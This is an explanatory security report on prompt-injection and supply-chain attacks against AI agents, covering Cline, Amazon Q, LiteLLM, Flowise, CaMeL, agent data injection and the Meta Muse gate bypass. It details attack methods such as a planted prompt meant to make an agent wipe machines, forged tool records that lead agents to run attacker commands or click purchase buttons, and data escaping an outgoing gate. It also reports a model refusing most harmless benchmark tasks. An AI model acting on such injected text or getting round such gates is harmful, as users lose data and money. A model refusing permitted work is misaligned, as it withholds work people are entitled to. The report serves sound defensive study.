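Bargury, who used an AI tool for the investigation, concludes with "HIGH confidence" that the person behind this issue stole the token and published the release. But the archive shows only the attempt. The attacker's script has disappeared, and nobody has published a log showing the agent following the instructions in the issue's title or the token leaving the nightly job. The release also came almost three weeks after the attempt, and no public evidence links the account that filed the issue to the person who used the token.

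SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the publisher exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Snyk's account is probably right, because the planted issue, the odd failures and the use of the token came in the order Khan's route would produce. If so, Cline is a documented case of an injection outside the laboratory that reached thousands of users. Neither Google nor Unit 42 found such a case in its survey of the web.

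### Amazon Q and LiteLLM

Amazon Q Developer is an AWS coding assistant available as a VS Code extension. In July 2025, an official release of the extension contained a planted prompt. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had more access than it should have. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public source, and AWS's build process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

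The added code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt telling it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A syntax error prevented the code from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS wrote that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end-users. Two days later it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. Every installed copy of 1.84.0 still contained the code, and AWS now told customers to stop using that version.

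The attack on LiteLLM reached far more machines, though it involved no prompt injection. LiteLLM is a Python library that agents and other programs use to connect to language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 with malware that collected passwords and access keys. Willison points out that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malware.

LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build system. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, name three causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026): all build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were stored there permanently, and the build system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a known version. A compromised copy of Trivy could therefore read credentials it did not need.

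Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner, made much the same mistake as Cline. It replaced its credentials on 1 March after an earlier break-in but missed some, and the attackers used the remaining access on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

Accounts differ on how long the two LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 47,000 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because it is the registry that distributed the packages. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window that covers all three estimates, to check which version they received.

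PyPI also used its figures to estimate how many people were accepting new versions without checking. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. The malicious versions got roughly 119,000 in 152 minutes, or 783 a minute, 46 per cent of the normal rate. PyPI infers that 40 to 50 per cent of installations fetched the latest version. The rest had pinned an older one, as LiteLLM's official container image did, and never received the malware.

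### Flowise and the cost of not updating

Pinning a version protects against a poisoned release but also keeps old flaws in place. Flowise, an open-source tool for building AI agents, had a flaw rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The tool ran some of the text in its MCP server settings as program code, with full privileges. The Hacker News reported that an attacker needed only an API token, the key programs use to connect to Flowise, to take over the Flowise server.

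Flowise's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6. An assessment dated 22 September 2025 in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59528* already notes that a demonstration of the attack existed. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that the security company VulnCheck saw the first real attacks in April 2026. GCVE marked the exploitation as confirmed on 10 April, 200 days after the September assessment.

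VulnCheck counted 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise on the public internet, but that includes copies already updated. All the attacks it saw came from one address, and it could have missed earlier attacks on servers it wasn't watching.

The case shows that owners should install patches, but not that they must do so at once, as it is often used to argue. An owner who waited a week would still have had the fix in place for more than six months before VulnCheck saw an attack. The owners at risk were those who didn't update at all. Attackers may exploit other flaws much sooner, though, and nobody knows on the day a patch is released how long they will take.

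The malicious releases, by contrast, were dangerous for hours. This is how four policies would have worked in the cases with known times:

| Owner's policy | Cline 2.3.0 (8 hours) | LiteLLM (about 2.5 hours) | Flowise (attacks seen after about 200 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every update at once | At risk | At risk | Protected |
| Wait three days | Protected | Protected | Protected from the third day |
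| Wait three days, except for security fixes | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Stay on one old version | Protected | Protected | At risk |

A three-day delay in installing updates might not have been enough to protect Amazon Q customers. CyberInsider reports that the attacker changed the source code on 13 July, ten days before AWS's first bulletin, and AWS doesn't state how long customers could download version 1.84.0.

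### Delay periods and their exception

A delay period, or "dependency cooldown", is a setting that makes a package manager ignore any version released less than a chosen number of days ago. The owner still gets updates, but a few days late. If a release is malicious, somebody has usually noticed by the time it is old enough to install.

Most of the major package managers for JavaScript and Python added such a setting, or an easier form of it, between September 2025 and April 2026, which was too late for many users. At the time of the LiteLLM attack, Python's standard installer, pip, accepted only a fixed calendar date. Its developers added a rolling delay a month later. Users of the alternative installer uv could already set one.

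StepSecurity says that most attacks of this kind come to light within 24 hours. It has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells a check with a default delay of two days, but the Cline and LiteLLM cases fit the claim. So does a third case in PyPI's report, a malicious release of the package telnyx, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

If everyone waited three days to install updates, nobody might notice a bad release on the first day. The Cline case suggests this worry is exaggerated, because StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release without relying on a victim's complaint. The LiteLLM case is less reassuring. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and with fewer early users the malware might have stayed up longer. A delay also won't protect against malware that stays hidden until after the waiting period.

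The main objection to a delay is that it also holds back security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used tools that propose updates to developers, skip the delay for security updates by default. With pip or uv, the owner can lift the delay by hand for a single package.

This exception works only if the tool can detect, or the owner knows, that a release fixes a security flaw. When a vendor publishes no advisory, the fix is delayed like any other release. Anthropic published none for the second sandbox flaw in Claude Code. The Flowise flaw had a CVE, so the exception could have applied.

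Someone with a stolen publishing token could describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The description alone would not affect tools that rely on a separate advisory database, but it might fool a person reading the release notes. Owners should therefore look for the advisory, not just the vendor's description, before manually lifting an update delay.

Delays in package managers don't cover every product. Editor extensions update through their own stores. Khan advised users of Cline's extension to turn off automatic updates until the company had confirmed that its releases were safe. Users who do this have to remember to turn automatic updates back on.

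### Credentials that expire

Vendors can make a malicious release harder to publish, while customers can only reduce their exposure to it. In both the Cline and LiteLLM cases, the attackers depended on credentials that stayed valid until someone revoked them.

With trusted publishing, the vendor stores no permanent token. The registry checks that a request comes from an approved build job and issues a short-lived credential. If an attacker had copied such a credential from Cline's nightly job around the end of January, it would have expired by 17 February. Cline's mistake in revoking tokens would not have mattered either, because there would have been no old token to revoke.

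Plate found that Cline had already set up trusted publishing for npm. As far as he could tell from the package records, Cline had not disabled the older kind of token, and the attacker used one. He recommends that developers disable the older tokens when they adopt trusted publishing, and Cline has now disabled its own.

Short-lived credentials would also have helped LiteLLM, but only with separate build environments, because malicious code running inside the publishing job can use a fresh credential before it expires. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner cannot access the publishing job.

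In the Amazon Q attack, the token's permissions probably mattered more than its lifetime. The attack would have failed if the token couldn't write to the source code, even if the token was long-lived.

These weaknesses are common. Filippo Valsorda surveyed 18 attacks on open-source projects from 2024 and 2025. According to Willison's summary, about five involved stolen long-lived credentials, and four involved GitHub jobs that outsiders could trigger and that could leak credentials. Trusted publishing would not address all the other causes, which included phishing and developers who handed a project to somebody untrustworthy.

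### Signed releases

A signature lets a customer check that a package comes from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. An attestation adds a signed record of the source code and the build job that produced the package.

Version 2.3.0 of Cline had no attestation, unlike earlier releases on npm, and this was one of the signs that StepSecurity and Endor Labs noticed. npm still installed the package, because an attestation protects customers only if somebody checks it. Plate wants package managers to be able to refuse a version without one, especially when earlier versions had them. He considers manual checks impractical for the hundreds or thousands of packages that a large project may pull in indirectly.

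Such a rule would sometimes block honest releases. In January 2026, StepSecurity flagged a new version of the coding agent Kilo Code that had no attestation and ran a new script during installation, like the bad Cline release a few weeks later. The Kilo Code release was legitimate, but the developers had moved their build process to a new repository and hadn't carried the attestations over.

The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their packages to PyPI without using the official build process. If LiteLLM had been producing attestations at the time, an installer that required an attestation from that process would have rejected the packages. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing and begun signing its container images.

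Signing would not have stopped the Amazon Q release. The malicious code was in AWS's own source, and AWS's build process packaged it, so an attestation would have been accurate even though the release contained the planted prompt. The same could have happened to Cline. An attacker who controlled the nightly job might have published from inside it, with a valid attestation, instead of stealing the token to use later.

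Protecting a release therefore also means controlling what can influence the build. Cline no longer uses shared caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It must now test that a replaced credential no longer works, because the management page had been wrong about this. Rizwan also writes that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. A stranger's issue could still mislead such an agent about which bugs are urgent, but the agent could not run the stranger's code.

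## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

Cline's plan to give its bug-sorting agents less access assumes that somebody will eventually deceive the model. Some researchers design whole agents on the same assumption. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025. Its harness provides part of the separation between instructions and data that a language model lacks.

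### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Priya's address in Monday's meeting notes and send her the budget. An ordinary agent fetches the notes, reads them and then decides what to do next, so a line planted in the notes can change its decision. A CaMeL agent decides first and reads afterwards. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its components, which would handle the request like this:

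1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short Python program: fetch the notes, extract Priya's address, fetch the budget, send the budget to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools.
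4. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes and that the budget came from the user's private files.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks these records against the owner's security policy. A policy might forbid sending a private file to anyone without permission to read it.

If the notes contain a planted instruction to send the whole mailbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it but can only return text. The program has no step that opens the mailbox, and the notes cannot add one. Outside text can still influence which of the branches written by the planning model the program takes. For example, if the program sends the budget only when the notes describe it as final, anyone who can edit the notes can affect whether it is sent.

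This works much like a parameterised query, because the operation is settled before any outside text arrives. But a parameterised query doesn't check that customers type their real names, and the same gap is more serious in an agent. The attacker's line might give a false address for Priya, and the program would send the budget there as planned. *SPA* (2026), which presents a related design for agents that handle a series of requests, notes that such an attack needs no malicious instruction, since a bank account number chosen by the attacker is enough. Only the policy check in step 5 can stop this, and only if the owner has written a suitable policy.

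The planning model also has to trust the descriptions of its tools. *SPA* points out that a malicious description can steer the model towards a compromised tool before the agent has read any outside text. Owners still need to be careful about which MCP servers they connect.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs the data's format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can read a tool's output and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues, like CaMeL's original developers, therefore added a full description of the results to every tool. They consider this modest work, done once for each set of tools.

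Using CaMeL in every agent still reduced the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. The average drop across five models was 21.6 percentage points, and for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it was 13.4 points. These figures cover 112 tasks, after excluding 29 that no agent could complete as written. The loss may keep shrinking as models get better at planning and writing code, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

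To measure security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains injections. According to their summary of earlier work, the original CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, such as marking outside text, at a fairly modest cost in completed tasks. Their own version divides the tools among several agents. They set no security policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. Each figure is the success rate over 949 attacks:

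| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without it. Some of Gray Swan's attacks did work on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark's attacks are too weak to show what CaMeL adds to a recent model. The better argument for the design is that injected text can't add a step to the plan, however it is worded, so the protection should also hold against new attacks.

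Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. An agent can't be hijacked during a task it refuses to do, so the 1.5 per cent figure may be too favourable.

### When one agent instructs another

All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents exploited the handover between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three agents running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator receives the user's request, a second agent reads a database, and a third sends messages. The user wants to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

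The database agent and the orchestrator treat the planted line as stored data, and their planning models never see it. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads the planted line and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". OpenClaw's separate reader agent has the same weakness.

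Rearranging the agents doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one agent in a multi-agent system has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent can instruct another, some request will make it read the data and include it in an instruction. If that agent only takes instructions, the agent above it can ask for the data and include it in a second instruction. Either way, the untrusted data reaches a planning model. The proof shows that such requests exist if the agents are flexible enough to carry them out, but not that they are common. In the benchmark, roughly nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded this way.

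The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter doesn't allow the instruction to depend on any tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

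This depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, warns that Python makes this difficult. A Python variable can change type while the program runs, an error can send the program down a different path, and a program can inspect and alter its own parts. The paper recommends a simpler language made for the purpose, and using CaMeL alongside a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email will let out any plausible message, but the interpreter can also check where the contents came from.

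### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most owners can't rebuild their agent around an interpreter, but they can withhold one of the abilities that an attack needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination he saw in EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Four months later, Meta turned this into a design rule. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

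- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file or paying a bill. Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

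| Agent | What the developer restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Actions and communication | The user confirms every booking and payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned |
| Web research assistant | Private data | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted text | A filter selects the agent's sources by author |

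The rule excludes much of the work people want agents to do. A mail agent can't read all incoming mail, search the whole mailbox and reply to anyone, all without asking. A shopping agent can't compare prices on unfamiliar sites and then pay with a saved card while its owner is asleep. Meta acknowledges that the rule suits background tasks poorly, because asking a person during them is disruptive or ineffective.

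An agent may also change its combination of abilities during a session. It could start by browsing the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

To apply the rule correctly, a reviewer has to look beyond the agent itself. Cline's sorting agent could reach the publishing credentials only through the shared cache, so a reviewer might have decided that it had no access to sensitive systems. Filtering by author can fail similarly. If Alice forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's text arrives from a trusted sender, much as Måløy's hidden instructions arrived in internal reports.

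### False facts instead of new instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that corrupts the facts an agent relies on to carry out the user's own request. The attack works without the model accepting a new instruction.

A mail tool typically returns each message as a record with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender's address, so the agent has reason to trust it, but the attacker writes the body. In agent data injection, the body imitates the layout of the tool's output. The model then mistakes part of the body for a separate message from another sender and acts on it.

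Ordinary software prevents this by marking punctuation inside the body so that the next program doesn't mistake it for the boundary of a field. This works because that program follows exact rules. A language model only estimates where the boundaries are, so it may read one message as two. In tests of GPT-5.2 with JSON, a common data format, imitations that used the wrong punctuation worked almost as often as those that used marked punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the time with JSON and 33.3 to 100 per cent with web-page data.

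Choi and colleagues also attacked real products in three ways:

- A product review contained text that looked like a button for reading more, but carried the number that the agent had assigned to the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that only had to summarise reviews clicked it. This worked against Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
- A comment on a GitHub issue imitated a second comment from one of the project's maintainers. The user had asked the agent to apply only a maintainer's fix, and it ran the attacker's command. This worked against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI.
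- The description of a pull request imitated a record of the agent having already read the code. The same three coding agents reviewed the harmless code in the forged record and merged the malicious code in the real request.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper appeared.

### Which defences the attack defeats

To compare defences, the researchers ran 96 AgentDojo tasks on GPT-5.2 with 935 ordinary instruction injections and 108 of the new attacks. The ordinary injections succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time without any added defence and no more than 0.7 per cent with one. The new attacks did far better:

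| Defence | How it works | New attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injections in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model judges whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One agent plans and others carry out the plan | 40.7% |
| Random field names | The harness adds characters that the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
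| CaMeL, no policy | Fixed plan and quarantined model | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The same, with policy checks on where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Policies limit individual tool calls | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The same as normal, but also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

The classifier flagged about a third of the ordinary injections but none of the new attacks, which contain no suspicious instructions. AlignmentCheck also detected little wrong, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred 14 of the 108 cases to a person and gave the right reason for only one.

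With no policy, CaMeL kept the plan intact, but the quarantined model misread the forged records and returned false values for the plan to use. The policy checks in the normal setting should have caught many of these false values, but Choi and colleagues found that the interpreter lost its record of a value's origin when the quarantined model extracted that value from a tool's output. They reported this to CaMeL's developers as a bug. The 23.1 per cent therefore reflects a fault in one implementation and is poor evidence about the design.

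The strict setting stopped every attack, using security policies that the researchers had extended to cover the agent's final answer. It also tracks indirect influence, for example when the contents of the notes determine whether the program sends a file. But with no attack present, the strict agent completed only 36.5 per cent of its tasks, against 86.5 per cent for the agent without added defences, and few owners would accept such a loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a much smaller loss, but they set no policies and used different tasks and models. Fixing the plan in advance may already be practical for some work, but checking the origin of every value still greatly reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete.

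Two less demanding measures, Progent and random field names, gave partial protection. Agents using them completed 81.4 and 83.3 per cent of their tasks, respectively. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers. Random names don't help when the attacker only has to add a plausible item to a list, such as a false transaction that the agent includes in a total.

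The Rule of Two works well where the owner has removed an ability. If a mail agent can't send messages, a forged sender can get no more out of it than an injected instruction could. If the owner instead restricts the agent to trusted senders, the result depends on where the check takes place. Code that reads the real sender's address before the model sees the email will reject the attacker's message. But if the check is an instruction telling the model to trust only Alice, an attacker can get past it by forging an email from her.

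Human approval, which the rule accepts when an agent has all three properties, did badly in these tests. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but didn't say which element it would click. The coding agents asked before running commands, but they based their explanations on the forged comment, so a careful user would have read that a maintainer recommended the command. Users would be more likely to notice the forgery if the harness showed them the comment's author as recorded by GitHub, without passing it through the model.

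### How data got past Meta Muse's outgoing gate

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel, send email and make payments. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* gives an outside estimate of 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. Muse reads outside text, holds private data and acts on the user's behalf. These are all three properties in Meta's own rule, so Muse needs either constant human approval or a reliable check on what it does.

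Meta built several boundaries around the model. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the agent handles substitute tokens instead of real passwords and payment details. A separate component called Sentinel controls outgoing traffic. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises each action. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it".

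In November, the security company NebuSec reported that a malicious web page could get data past this gate. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the attack:

1. Muse uses the Chromium browser to produce PDFs. When the researchers had it export their page, a flaw let the page run code in the agent's environment.
2. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests let that code send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. The code could also change what Muse remembered about the user.
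3. The researchers then used flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to escape the agent's container and take full control of the virtual machine. This gave them the credentials that Meta had kept away from the agent and removed Sentinel's remaining restrictions.

The page attacked the browser directly, so once Muse had agreed to export the page, even a model that never followed injected instructions would not have protected the user. If the user had asked for the export, neither better training nor CaMeL's fixed plan would have caught the attack.

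Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as the agent, and the operating system keeps the two apart, so anyone who takes over the operating system also controls the gate. A gate on a separate machine should withstand that takeover, although the weakness in step 2 could still have let data through.

NebuSec's attack did not escape a single user's virtual machine to reach the host computer or other users. NebuSec tested it in a controlled environment, and TechRadar knew of no use by criminals. The researchers say Meta fixed every flaw before they published. According to El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز*, an Arabic news report, Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes or said whether anyone had accessed users' data beforehand.

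### Why a flaw in the gate is easier to close

Meta disclosed two other flaws in Muse on 2 November, and they show the difference between repairing software and making a model harder to deceive. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes how Meta dealt with them.

Before Muse's launch, a researcher found a way to read both conversations and access tokens on Meta's test machines. A service trusted any request with a certain header, which a local proxy added. When Meta moved the system and added a second proxy, outside requests could carry the header too. Meta shut down the service, removed the assumption that local requests were trustworthy, and paid the researcher $300,000. If the repair is complete, the header no longer grants access, however an attacker writes the request.

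The other flaw earned $90,000. A malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and caused the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. This closely resembles agent data injection. Meta says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it, but nobody knows how many other variations they miss. eWEEK notes that Meta published no independent test of the classifiers and no figure for how often they block harmless pages.

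A programmer can usually trace a flaw like the first one to a particular assumption in the code, and correcting that assumption can block every request of that kind, including ones nobody has tried. When a model accepts a forged message as genuine, there is no equivalent line of code to correct.

But a conclusive repair fixes only the flaw that somebody found. Muse's boundaries will need further patches as long as they depend on Chromium and the Linux kernel, which are very large programs. Later changes can also undo a boundary. Trusting the label may have been reasonable when only local requests could carry it, but it became dangerous when Meta added the second proxy. Claude Code's network sandbox was also enforced outside the model, and an empty list left it open.

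A patch may not conclusively fix a vulnerability when the security boundary relies on the user. In September, another researcher found that a malicious page could expose a user's virtual machine if the user asked Muse to process the page and then clicked "allow" on a security notice. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* reports that Meta responded by making the warnings clearer and more prominent. In its description of the Rule of Two, Meta gives the example of a user blindly confirming a warning to show how a design that follows the rule can still fail.
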